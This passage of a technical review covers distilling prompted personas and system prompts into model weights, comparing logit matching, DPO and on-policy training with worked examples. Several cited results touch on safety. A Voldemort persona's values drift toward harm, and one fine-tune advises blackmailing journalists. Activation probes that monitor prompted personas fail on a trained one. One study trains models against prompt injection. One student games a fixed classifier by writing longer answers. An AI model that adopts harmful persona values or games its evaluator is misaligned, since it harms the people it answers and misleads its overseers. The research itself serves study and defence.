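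Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, borrows a definition from cryptography. A judge receives answers from either the teacher or the student and guesses which model wrote them. The judge's advantage is the distance between its accuracy and the 50 percent it would get by guessing:

$$\text{advantage} = \left|\Pr[\text{correct}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

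A student is indistinguishable from the prompted model at level $\epsilon$ if no judge of a specified kind has an advantage above $\epsilon$. The definition also specifies the range of questions the judge can ask, and limits how many it can ask and how much computation it can use.

Hasan applied this to ordinary distillation from larger models into smaller ones, with no persona prompt. Hasan trained the students on 4,000 teacher answers and tested them on 1,000 new questions. For the Qwen models, the average similarity in meaning between the student's answers and the teacher's rose from 0.788 to 0.862. A judge model from the Llama family, shown one answer from each, identified the teacher's 65.8 percent of the time before distillation and 58.1 percent after it. These figures include only the cases where the judge gave the same verdict with the answers in reverse order. The remaining differences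 were most apparent in formatting, technical questions, and questions with typos or other noise.

The judge's 58 percent accuracy, only slightly better than guessing, is for a single pair of answers. If its errors were independent, a majority vote over about 100 questions would identify the teacher roughly 95 percent of the time. Regular users also see many answers, so they may notice differences that a single pair wouldn't reveal.

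The result also depends on the judge. For the Llama student, one trained classifier fell to 49.9 percent, about chance, while another reached 54.5 percent. Hasan's judge had only 3 billion parameters, and an attentive person or a stronger model might do better.

### Recent comparisons of prompted and trained personas

In *OSPD*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distilled literary characters into a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The teacher had a full profile of about 2,000 tokens. The student kept a 100-token summary with the character's name and main traits, so it had to learn only what the summary left out.

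Before any training, a judge model gave the model 76.2 out of 100 with the full profile and 58.1 with the summary. The gap was 5.2 points for the character's identity and 28.5 for knowledge, so questions about who the character is would have shown little difference between the two. The average KL divergence between the token probabilities in the two conditions was 0.42, but 23 percent of tokens had a divergence above 1. These were mostly the character's own terms, facts and turns of phrase, and an average over all tokens would partly hide a failure to learn them.

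The paper's main measure is an "internalization ratio", the trained model's score with the summary divided by its score with the full profile. Its method reached 0.86, compared with 0.71 for ordinary fine-tuning. The ratio doesn't subtract a baseline, so it isn't a recovery score. The untrained model's scores of 58.1 and 76.2 already give a ratio of 0.76, though on a different test. The ratio would also rise if training made the model worse at using a full profile.

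In the same study, the student's score on a five-point scale fell by only 0.08 on characters who were absent from training but came from familiar genres. Much of its improvement is therefore probably general skill at playing a character from a short description, rather than knowledge of particular characters.

In *Personascope* (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues used several methods to give GPT-4.1 the persona of Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. They scored each version from 0 to 1 on how fully it adopted the identity and on how far its answers to moral questions drifted towards harm.

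| How the model got the persona | Identity | Drift in values |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the input | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning, active only with a special tag | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt with an instruction to stay in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| System prompt reading only "You are Lord Voldemort." | 0.85 | 0.18 |

The prompted and trained versions gave nearly identical answers when asked who they were. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version prompted with examples refused, but the ordinary fine-tune suggested finding compromising material on the journalists. These results show that a persona's name and voice can transfer without its values, which a developer would miss by only asking the trained model to introduce itself. They do not show how well context distillation works, because the fine-tuning seems to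 have used facts about the character instead of the prompted model's answers.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a difference that no behavioural test would find. The researchers used linear probes, simple formulas that predict a model's preferences from its internal activations. Probes usually carried over between prompted personas, with correlations of 0.4 to 0.7. When the researchers trained a sadistic persona into the weights, the model behaved in character, but the correlations were −0.10 and 0.05. The result covers only one persona in one model, but if it holds more widely, a monitoring tool built on a prompted persona could fail on a trained model that behaves identically.

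### What a sound test needs

The prompted teacher's answers to the same question vary from one attempt to the next, so even a perfect copy would not match them exactly. A tester should therefore have the teacher answer every question twice and measure the similarity between the two sets of answers. If that similarity is 0.87, a student that scores 0.86 against the teacher is nearly as close as a perfect copy would be, but if it is 0.98, the same student is still far from matching the teacher. Token-level divergence does not need this baseline, because it compares the probabilities themselves and a perfect copy scores exactly zero.

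*Harness-Zero* (2026) studies distilling the tools, memory and written skills that surround an AI agent. It tested each habit, such as inspecting a spreadsheet before editing it, only on tasks where the teacher (the original model with these aids) showed the habit and the same model without them never did. The student inspected the file first on all 32 tasks for that habit, but ran its final script on only 52 of 75 (69 percent), a difference that an overall average would have hidden. These scores need to be compared with how often the teacher repeats its own behavior. If the teacher runs the script only most of the time, it would also fall short of 75 on a second attempt, and the student's 69 percent may be closer to that ceiling than it looks. The method also misses habits that the student shows and the teacher does not.

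The test questions should differ in kind from the training questions. Bhargava and colleagues tested the sad model on new questions from the same dataset as its training questions, and Hasan's test questions came from the same templates as the training set. Such tests can show whether a student model has memorised answers, but not whether Marlow is still plain-spoken when someone asks for a poem or help with a spreadsheet.

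Berczi and colleagues found that the wording of questions also affects how often the Voldemort persona explains away knowledge it should not have. The rate was 0.94 with leading questions and 0.55 with open ones.

Testing for rare behaviour requires questions designed to provoke it. If the teacher does something once in 500 answers, a test with 200 ordinary questions has about a two in three chance of containing no example. To test whether the student has learned to admit ignorance, a tester has to ask about things Marlow could not know and compare how often the teacher and the student reply that they don't know.

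Finally, the judge should not be the teacher or a closely related model, because it may favour answers that resemble its own. Berczi and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge GPT-4.1, so they repeated the scoring of four Voldemort versions with Claude Haiku 4.5. The identity scores changed by at most 0.01 and the ranking of the methods stayed the same, but the drift in values under the system prompt fell from 0.64 to 0.58. Adding a second judge takes little extra work, and a change of 0.06 would matter when comparing a teacher and student that are nearly alike.

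## Copying sampled answers versus matching the teacher's probabilities

A developer can train a student to match its prompted teacher using either of two signals. In sampled-output fine-tuning, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's written answers. In logit matching, the student learns to give every possible next token the same probability the teacher gives it. (Logits are the raw scores a model converts into probabilities.) Askell and colleagues matched probabilities in 2021, while the Thinking Machines recipe fine-tunes on text. In principle both signals lead to the same student, but they differ in noise and in the compute and teacher access they require.

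### Why the ideal student is the same

For a question $x$, fine-tuning on sampled answers minimises the average negative log-probability that the student gives to them:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_0(\cdot \mid C, x)}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The average runs over answers $y$ from the prompted teacher. Adding and subtracting $\log p_0(y \mid C, x)$ inside the brackets splits the loss into two parts:

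$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid C, x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big) + H\big(p_0(\cdot \mid C, x)\big)$$

The first part is the forward KL, the divergence with the teacher as $P$. The second is the entropy of the teacher's answers, which measures how varied they are. Training the student does not change the entropy, so minimising $L$ also minimises the forward KL.

Bhargava and colleagues derive the link to logit matching by splitting the divergence between whole answers into one term per token:

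$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid C, x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid C, x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the teacher's answer before position $t$. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers therefore has the same ideal solution as matching the teacher's probabilities at each position of those answers.

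Training on sampled answers is equivalent to matching the teacher's probabilities only on average over many answers. If a developer collects one answer per question and trains on it repeatedly, the loss is lowest when the student reproduces those exact answers.

### A pirate with three greetings

Suppose the persona prompt describes a pirate and an answer can open with only three words. The teacher gives "Ahoy" a probability of 0.6, "Hello" 0.3 and "Hi" 0.1. The untrained student gives them 0.05, 0.65 and 0.30. The forward KL is

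$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.05} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.65} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.3} \approx 1.15 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural. The derivative of this KL divergence with respect to a token's logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which is −0.55 for "Ahoy". Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its derivative. The same formula applies when the student learns from a single sampled word, with the teacher's probability set to 1 for that word and 0 for the others. The last four columns of the table show how each signal changes the student's logits, in units of the learning rate.

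| First word | Teacher | Student | Full distribution | Sampled "Ahoy" | Sampled "Hello" | Sampled "Hi" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahoy | 0.60 | 0.05 | +0.55 | +0.95 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hello | 0.30 | 0.65 | −0.35 | −0.65 | +0.35 | −0.65 |
| Hi | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.30 | +0.70 |

A training step on the teacher's full distribution raises "Ahoy" and lowers the other two. The teacher produces "Hello" three times in ten, and a step on that sample raises "Hello" and slightly lowers "Ahoy", which moves the student away from the persona. With a learning rate of 1 applied directly to the logits, one step on the full distribution cuts the divergence from 1.15 to 0.71, while one step on "Hello" increases it to 1.28.

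The sampled updates are still correct on average. Weighting the three updates for "Ahoy" by the teacher's probabilities gives 0.6 × 0.95 − 0.3 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.55, the same as the full update. Fine-tuning on sampled text therefore reaches the same result as matching the teacher's probabilities, but it needs many samples for the errors to cancel out.

Training on sampled answers adds noise even where the student already matches the teacher. If both give "ship" and "boat" a probability of 0.5, matching the teacher's probabilities produces no update, but training on a sampled "ship" raises the logit for "ship" by 0.5 and lowers the logit for "boat" by 0.5. A persona leaves many of the words in an answer unchanged, so much of the training on sampled text consists of this noise.

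The averaging argument also depends on the teacher answering at a temperature of 1. The model divides its logits by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so values below 1 make likely tokens even more likely. At a temperature of 0.25, the teacher would open with "Ahoy" 94 percent of the time instead of 60, and at 0 it would do so every time. A student trained on those answers would learn to answer more predictably than the prompted teacher does at a temperature of 1.

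### What the noise costs in practice

Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, though they distilled documents instead of personas. Their teacher was Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a document in its input, and the student was the same model with a LoRA adapter and no document. Both methods used the same training questions, 30 for each test question. They tested the student on 1,000 questions from each of four sources: Wikipedia, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. Averaged over the four sources, the accuracies were as follows:

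| Temperature of the teacher's answers | Trained on text | Trained on probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80.7% | 87.3% |
| 1.5 | 78.3% | 88.4% |

The row for 0.25 is the fairest test of the training signal, because both methods used answers from the same model at the same temperature. Answers sampled at higher temperatures are more varied and contain more mistakes. They hurt the student trained to copy them, but slightly helped the one trained to match the teacher's probabilities on them. In the table, logit matching also used a temperature of 2 for both models' probabilities, which gives unlikely tokens more weight without changing the ideal solution. With that temperature set to 1 and answers sampled at 1.5, logit matching averaged 86.8 percent, so it kept most of its advantage.

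Kujanpää and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on text needed about ten times as many training questions to equal the results of logit matching with 20 training questions per test question. Fine-tuning never reached logit matching's best results, although the two methods share an ideal solution. This is probably because the fine-tuned students trained for about ten passes on answers sampled at a temperature of 0.25, so their training target was not quite the teacher's distribution. Logit matching requires an extra run of the teacher at every step, but it took less time overall because it needed far fewer examples.

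Matching the teacher's probabilities also did less damage. On six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the original model averaged 38.3 percent, the student trained on probabilities 34.0 percent, and the student trained on text 31.9 percent. Kujanpää and colleagues attribute the difference to the disturbances described above, which overwrite knowledge the model already had.

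Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, found a larger difference when they trained models to ignore malicious instructions hidden in web pages and emails. The teacher saw the clean text, while the student saw either the same text or a version with an attack inserted and learned to match the teacher's probabilities in both cases. The team measured how far each student had moved from the original Gemma model on 500 ordinary questions. After training on 5,000 examples, the forward KL was 0.001 for logit matching and 0.044 for fine-tuning on fixed answers. After 10,000 examples, it was 0.0016 and 0.061.

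The comparison held the training contexts and the number of steps constant, but the target answers changed along with the loss, so the 44-fold difference does not measure sampling noise alone. The logit-matching loss also directly rewarded staying close to the original model on clean text. Neither study measured fidelity to a persona. The advantage of matching probabilities should be at least as large there, because a persona allows more acceptable wordings than a factual question does, so a single sampled answer should be less informative.

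### Storing fewer probabilities

To match the teacher's probabilities, the developer needs access to them, and storing them all can take a lot of space. For 4,096 questions with 200-token answers, a vocabulary of 100,000 and two bytes per number, a full record would take about 164 gigabytes. Kujanpää and colleagues avoid storing the probabilities by running the same network twice, with the LoRA adapter switched off for the teacher and on for the student. They can also save the teacher's outputs once and reuse them, which takes storage but avoids running the teacher again.

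A common way to save space is to keep only the $k$ most likely tokens at each position and pool the rest into one remainder category, as Askell and colleagues did with 50 tokens. Dhouib and colleagues keep 256. If $V_k$ is the set of tokens kept, the remainder is

$$q_{\text{rest}} = 1 - \sum_{v \in V_k} q(v)$$

for the teacher, and the same sum over the same tokens gives the student's remainder. The loss is the KL divergence over these $k+1$ categories. In their data the teacher's remainder was usually around 0.00001, so almost nothing was lost.

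In the pirate example, keeping only "Ahoy" and pooling the other two words gives a divergence of 1.145 instead of 1.149. But pooling ignores how the remaining probability is split, so the loss is zero once the student gives "Ahoy" 0.6, even if it puts 0.39 on "Hi" and 0.01 on "Hello". The pooled divergence is never larger than the full divergence. Dropping the remainder and rescaling what is left would be much worse, since with $k = 1$ the target would become "Ahoy" every time.

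Snell and colleagues instead approximated the teacher's distribution by drawing 100 tokens from it at each position and using their frequencies as the target. For the pirate, this would give about 60 draws of "Ahoy", with a standard deviation of about 5, so the target would usually fall between 0.5 and 0.7. A token with a probability of 0.001 would appear in about a tenth of such sets, with a frequency of about 0.01. Its frequency would therefore be correct on average, whereas a top-$k$ list might omit the token every time. Drawing 100 tokens removes most of the noise in the choice of next word, but not the noise in which answer the teacher happened to be writing, because all 100 continue the same text.

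Bhargava and colleagues tested how many of the teacher's top logits a student needs, using a prompt that told the model to repeat the user's message with its words in reverse order. For a given dataset size, they found a threshold below which the student did not generalise, though they do not give the number in their text. They suspect that more data can make up for fewer logits, which fits the pirate example and Kujanpää and colleagues' results. Reversing words is a single, unusual task with one right answer, so the threshold for a persona could be quite different.

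### When only text will do

Some teachers do not provide probabilities: many commercial APIs return text without logits, as Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) point out in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. Logit matching also requires the teacher and student to divide text into tokens in the same way. If one model's vocabulary has "Ahoy" as a single token and the other's has "Ah" and "oy", there is no common list of options to compare. This can happen within a model family. Kujanpää and colleagues could not match the logits of larger Qwen2.5 models with the 3-billion-parameter version because its vocabulary was different. Neither obstacle arises when the teacher is the student's starting model and the developer has its weights.

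Wiliński and colleagues used an API teacher for something close to a persona. They gave GPT-5.1 one system prompt for answering adults and a stricter one for answering children, then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the answers. The student received a generic prompt and a marker for the audience instead of those system prompts. When a judge model compared the student's answers with the original Qwen model's, the student won 57.9 percent of decided comparisons after training on 500 answers and 79.0 percent after 4,000. These win rates measure answer quality and don't show how closely the student matches GPT-5.1.

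A teacher from another model family passes on its own habits along with the persona's. When Kujanpää and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on answers from a much larger Qwen model, accuracy on the Reddit questions was 60.5 percent, compared with 69.8 percent when they used Llama's own answers. They suspect that the training mainly taught the student to imitate an unfamiliar style.

A developer can change sampled text, which gives it a clear advantage over probabilities. In the Marlow example, the prompted teacher began 10 percent of its answers with "Congratulations". If the developer removes those answers, fine-tuning on the rest gives the student a target probability of zero for that opening. Logit matching on the same remaining answers would still give it a target of 0.10, because removing answers doesn't change the teacher's probabilities at the first position.

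Editing works similarly. If a developer deletes a needless "Speaking as a librarian" from a hundred answers, a student trained on the edited text will not learn the phrase from those answers. The teacher's probabilities at that point in the text would still favour the phrase. Filtering and editing both deliberately give up some fidelity to the teacher to get a better Marlow.

Training can leave out the teacher's reasoning with either signal, as Snell and colleagues' scratchpad experiments showed, but this removes much of the benefit of using probabilities. Suppose the teacher concludes "Marlow would advise against this" in 60 percent of its attempts and the opposite in the rest. Once it has written down a conclusion, it gives nearly all the probability to the matching answer. The student then learns little more from those probabilities than from the answer itself, and can learn the 60–40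 split only from repeated attempts.

### A current recipe

The Thinking Machines recipe consists of one script that collects the teacher's answers and another that fine-tunes the student on them. The example in the documentation uses Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as both teacher and student. The prompt contains instructions for labeling texts with one of 13 language codes.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 406* runs a small version of this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The teacher receives about 245 words of rules and labels 12 sentences, once each, at a temperature of 0. The code puts each label into a standard one-line answer, and the student trains on these answers for ten steps with a rank-32 LoRA adapter. On a different set of sentences, the teacher and student both score 10 out of 12. Both mislabel the Turkish sentence as English and the Urdu one as Arabic, so the student has copied the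 teacher's mistakes along with its rules. The full recipe uses 2,100 sentences and goes through them four times.

Thinking Machines Lab lists safety guidelines among the prompts that suit this method, and warns that complex prompts may need many varied examples. A persona would also need a higher temperature than a labeling task. Sampling one answer at a temperature of 0 loses little when each sentence has one correct label, but with a persona it would capture only the teacher's most likely reply to a novelist. Sampling several answers per question at a temperature of 1 would better match the derivation's assumptions.

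### Training on pairs of answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a way to train a model on pairs of answers, one "chosen" and one "rejected". Developers usually get the labels from people or a judge model. For a persona they can skip the judging: the chosen answer $y^+$ comes from the model with the persona prompt, and the rejected answer $y^-$ comes from the same model without it. The student minimises

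$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that the developer sets. Each fraction compares the student with the original model. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the loss falls as the gap between the two log-ratios widens.

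*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) used a closely related method to teach models instructions such as leaving emojis out of emails to one's boss. The model wrote the rejected answer, then revised it to follow the instruction, and the revision served as the chosen answer.

DPO adds an explicit push away from the model's default voice. Fine-tuning on "At that length, probably not" lowers the probability of "Congratulations on finishing!" only because the probabilities must sum to one. DPO's training data includes the congratulations as an answer to avoid.

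In exchange, DPO gives up the guarantee that the ideal student matches the teacher. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the distribution that minimises the loss when the chosen and rejected answers are independent. For prompted and unprompted pairs it is

$$p^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_0(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_0(y \mid C, x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

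The solution is the prompted teacher only when $\beta$ is 1, because the original model's probabilities then cancel. If we treat each of the pirate's greetings as a complete answer, we get the following.

| $\beta$ | Ahoy | Hello | Hi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| 1 (the teacher) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | <0.01 |
| 0.1 | >0.99 | <0.01 | <0.01 |

Stephan and colleagues derive the same formula and describe the result for $\beta$ below 1 as a sharpened version of the prompted model, with a penalty on answers to which the unprompted model assigns high probability. Values well below 1 are common. *daDPO* (2025), a study of distilling conversational ability into smaller models, searched over 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The exaggeration may suit a developer who wants a stronger persona than the prompt produces, but it makes the trained model a less faithful copy of the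 prompted one.

Even $\beta = 1$ can overshoot if the developer fine-tunes on the teacher's answers first, because the fine-tuned model then replaces $p_0(y \mid x)$ as the reference at the front of the formula. If the fine-tuned model already matches the teacher and the rejected answers still come from the original model, the ideal probability of "Ahoy" is again 0.98. The developer can avoid this by drawing new rejected answers from the fine-tuned model. The chosen and rejected answers then have the same distribution, so the loss leaves the student unchanged.

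The formula describes an ideal minimum, and real training can go wrong on the way there. Dhouib and colleagues show why DPO can make the chosen answer less likely. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the directions in weight space that most quickly raise the log-probability of the chosen and rejected answers. A small training step moves the weights along $g^+ - g^-$, and both answers become less likely whenever

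$$\|g^+\|^2 < g^+ \cdot g^- < \|g^-\|^2$$

DPO can make Marlow's answer less likely when it has a lot in common with the default answer, as two replies to the same question often do. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of Marlow's answer by 5 and that of the default answer by 30. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.08, although the student is now about 150 times less likely to write Marlow's answer. In Dhouib and colleagues' experiment, DPO moved the model's probabilities on ordinary questions 29 times as far as logit matching did, but not as far as fine-tuning on text did.

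Wiliński and colleagues used their 4,000 answers from GPT-5.1 to compare DPO with fine-tuning. The model trained with DPO alone won 46.9 percent of comparisons with the original model, which is no detectable improvement. Fine-tuning followed by DPO won 82.0 percent and fine-tuning alone won 79.0 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals. GPT-5.1's text was probably unlikely under the small Qwen model before training, and DPO can reduce its loss by making the rejected answers less likely without making text like GPT-5.1's much more likely. This should be less of a problem when the same model generates both answers in a pair, one with a prompt and one without.

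The chosen answers seem to matter more than the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues found that better chosen answers consistently improved performance, while performance changed little when they varied the quality of the rejected answers and kept the chosen ones fixed. They also show that if the rejected answers keep coming from the student as it trains, a simplified version of DPO reduces to fine-tuning on the chosen answers. For a persona, this means the quality of the prompted teacher is the main limit on the result, much as it is without DPO.

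Developers can add a KL term to the loss to move the student's probabilities back toward the teacher's. *daDPO* includes this variant in its comparisons, with weights between 0.1 and 0.4. The term requires the teacher's probabilities, so developers can't use it with a teacher that provides only text.

Wiliński and colleagues' own method, PARED, uses only text. A simple classifier learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's using eight features, including length and ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. The student then writes new answers, and reinforcement learning rewards the ones that look like the teacher's. When applied to the fine-tuned model, PARED won 85.8 percent of comparisons if the classifier was retrained on the student's latest answers. With a fixed classifier, the student learned to write longer answers because they scored well, and its average length rose from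 574 to 1,480 tokens. The classifier then usually rated the student's answers as more typical of the teacher than the teacher's own.

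## Training on the teacher's answers versus the student's own

Fine-tuning and logit matching, as described so far, are off-policy, meaning that they train the student on text it did not write. That text is the teacher's answers or, in Anthropic's 2021 work, material from the internet. In on-policy training, the student answers each question, and the teacher supplies probabilities for every token of the student's answer. The usual argument for on-policy training is that a model in use has to continue its own text, including any mistakes.

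### Exposure bias

Exposure bias is the mismatch between the text a model continues in training and the text it continues in use. Suppose a student trained only on Marlow's answers begins its reply to the novelist with "What an achievement!" The prompted teacher almost never opens that way, so the training answers contain few or no examples of Marlow continuing from there. The teacher might continue with "But few publishers want 300,000 words." The student is more likely to keep congratulating the novelist, as the original model would.

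The cost of a mistake depends on whether the student recovers. Suppose it slips with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each of $T$ tokens and then stays out of character. The expected number of out-of-character tokens is about

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T-t) \approx \frac{\epsilon T^2}{2}$$

With a slip rate of 0.001 and an answer of 200 tokens, a student that never recovers from a slip loses about 20 tokens on average. A student that recovers at once loses $\epsilon T$, or 0.2 tokens. Doubling the answer's length quadruples the first loss and doubles the second.

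The squared term comes from research on imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) applies the bound to text generation and reports that models trained to predict the next word of existing text accumulate errors. In the experiments in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019), by contrast, a language model still wrote fairly good text after 100-token openings with their words shuffled.

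The squared growth in error is therefore a worst case. But a character is harder to recover than good English. A student can write fluent, sensible sentences after "What an achievement!" and still not sound like Marlow.

### The on-policy procedure

Ye and colleagues brought on-policy training to context distillation in February 2026. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The student receives a batch of 128 questions without the prompt and writes a complete answer to each.
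2. The teacher receives the prompt, the question and the student's answer. It writes nothing, but in a single pass it gives its own next-token probabilities at every position in that answer.
3. At each position, the training code computes the reverse KL, the divergence with the student as $P$, over the 256 tokens that the student considers most likely.
4. The code averages these divergences and adjusts the student's weights to lower the average.
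5. The updated student answers a new batch of questions.

For one question $x$ and prompt $C$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_0(\cdot \mid C, x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

If the student generates "What an achievement!", the teacher processes those words with Marlow's description in its input. It gives "achievement" a low probability and "But" a high probability as the start of the next sentence. Training moves the student towards both probabilities, so the student is trained at the point where it went wrong.

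*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) explains that the training code usually treats the finished answer as fixed. An early token therefore gets no credit for leading to text on which the two models agree. The student learns to choose a better next token at each position it reaches, and its answers change only as a result.

By default, the teacher keeps its original weights during training. Ye and colleagues also tried updating the teacher along with the student, but training sometimes diverged. For a medical prompt and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy was 50.0 percent with the updated teacher and 56.8 percent with the frozen one.

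Like logit matching, on-policy training needs the teacher's probabilities. It also produces no teacher-written answers to edit, so a developer who dislikes one of the teacher's habits has to change the prompt instead.

### Reverse KL on the pirate's greeting

In the pirate example, the teacher gives "Ahoy", "Hello" and "Hi" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the untrained student gives them 0.05, 0.65 and 0.30. The reverse KL is

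$$0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.6} + 0.65\ln\frac{0.65}{0.3} + 0.30\ln\frac{0.30}{0.1} \approx 0.71 \text{ nats}$$

The forward KL between the same distributions was 1.15. Its only positive term was for "Ahoy", which had a high probability under the teacher and a low one under the student. In the reverse KL, the term for "Ahoy" was slightly negative, and the loss came from the two words to which the student assigned too much probability.

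The two divergences also change the student at different speeds. Write $q_v$ for the student's probability of a token, $p_v$ for the teacher's and $D$ for the reverse KL. The derivative of $D$ with respect to the token's logit is

$$q_v\left(\ln\frac{q_v}{p_v} - D\right)$$

A training step on the reverse KL therefore changes the logits for "Ahoy", "Hello" and "Hi" by +0.16, −0.04 and −0.12 times the learning rate. The forward KL gave +0.55, −0.35 and −0.20. The factor $q_v$ makes the change small for any word the student rarely uses, which is a disadvantage when the persona has traits that the unprompted model almost never shows.

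The choice matters most when the student cannot match the teacher exactly. Suppose training could produce only one of these two students:

| Student | Ahoy | Hello | Hi | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Broad | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The forward KL is lower for the broad student, which gives reasonable probability to every word the teacher outputs but outputs "Hi" four times as often as the teacher does. The reverse KL is lower for the narrow student, which nearly always outputs the teacher's most common word. A student that always output "Ahoy" would have a reverse KL of only 0.51, but its forward KL would be infinite because it would give two of the teacher's words zero probability.

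If the student can match the teacher exactly, both divergences reach zero at that match. Zucchet and Linderman also show that the gradients of the two divergences become nearly identical once the student is close to the teacher. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that this equivalence assumes a large enough student and perfect optimisation, conditions rarely met in practice. In persona distillation, the student is usually as large as the teacher, but training may stop after 50 steps, well short of an exact match.

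Ye and colleagues say the reverse KL keeps the student to the teacher's likely behaviour instead of spreading probability too thinly across responses. *PolicyAlign* (2026), a method for distilling safety policies, uses the reverse KL because avoiding responses that break the policy matters more there than reproducing every acceptable one. This choice makes less sense for a character like Marlow, whose charm lies in variety, because always answering in his most typical manner would soon become tiresome.

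The direction of the KL and the source of the text are separate choices, although developers often change them together. Zucchet and Linderman varied them independently and found that on-policy students are less varied because of the reverse KL, not because they train on their own text. At a local optimum of the forward KL, the student's average entropy equals the teacher's plus the remaining divergence, so an imperfect student is more varied than its teacher. The reverse KL usually makes the student less varied than its teacher. Adding a prompt tends to make the teacher less varied than the unprompted model, and the divergence settings that worked best in Zucchet and Linderman's self-distillation experiments offset this. A developer who wants the student to learn from its own mistakes and still give varied answers can combine on-policy text with the forward KL.

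### Results on system prompts

Ye and colleagues tested their method on two system prompts that another program had optimised for accuracy. The first describes a knowledgeable assistant for medical questions, and the second an analytical assistant that judges statements. Neither describes a character the way Marlow's prompt does. The tests were multiple-choice medical questions and yes-or-no decisions about whether a text is offensive or hateful. The student learned from the explanations as well as the answers, but the tests scored only the answers.

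The last two columns of the table apply the recovery score to their accuracy figures.

| Task | Model | Unprompted | Prompted | Off-policy | On-policy | Recovery, off-policy | Recovery, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Medical | Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 | 1.66 | 2.41 |
| Medical | Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 | 1.95 | 2.56 |
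| Safety | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 | 1.41 | 1.93 |
| Safety | Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 1.36 | 1.35 |
| Safety | Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 | 2.19 | 2.50 |

On-policy training did better in five of the six comparisons and was 0.2 points behind in the sixth. Most of the margins are small compared with the standard error of about two points on each accuracy, although the standard error of a difference is smaller when both students answer the same questions. The two gaps of four to five points, for the smaller Llama and for Qwen on medical questions, are the most convincing.

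The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of training on the student's own answers. The off-policy students learned from the teacher's answers with the forward KL, and the on-policy students learned from their own answers with the reverse KL, so either the source of the answers or the direction of the KL could explain the difference.

On-policy training also did less damage to the student's other abilities. When Ye and colleagues distilled the safety prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model into a 3-billion-parameter one, the on-policy student kept its original accuracy on medical questions, while the off-policy student scored about 4 points lower.

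### Students that outscore their teachers

Every recovery score in the table is above 1. For the larger Llama on medical questions, the calculation is

$$\frac{76.7 - 68.4}{72.2 - 68.4} = \frac{8.3}{3.8} \approx 2.18$$

The student gained more than twice as much from training as the teacher gained from the prompt. The extra improvement is welcome in a medical assistant, but it means the student departed from its teacher. The loss is lowest when the two models give the same probabilities, so a perfect copy would match the teacher's score of 72.2, apart from sampling variation. The student scored 4.5 points higher, so the two models differed on at least 22 of the 500 questions, and perhaps on many more.

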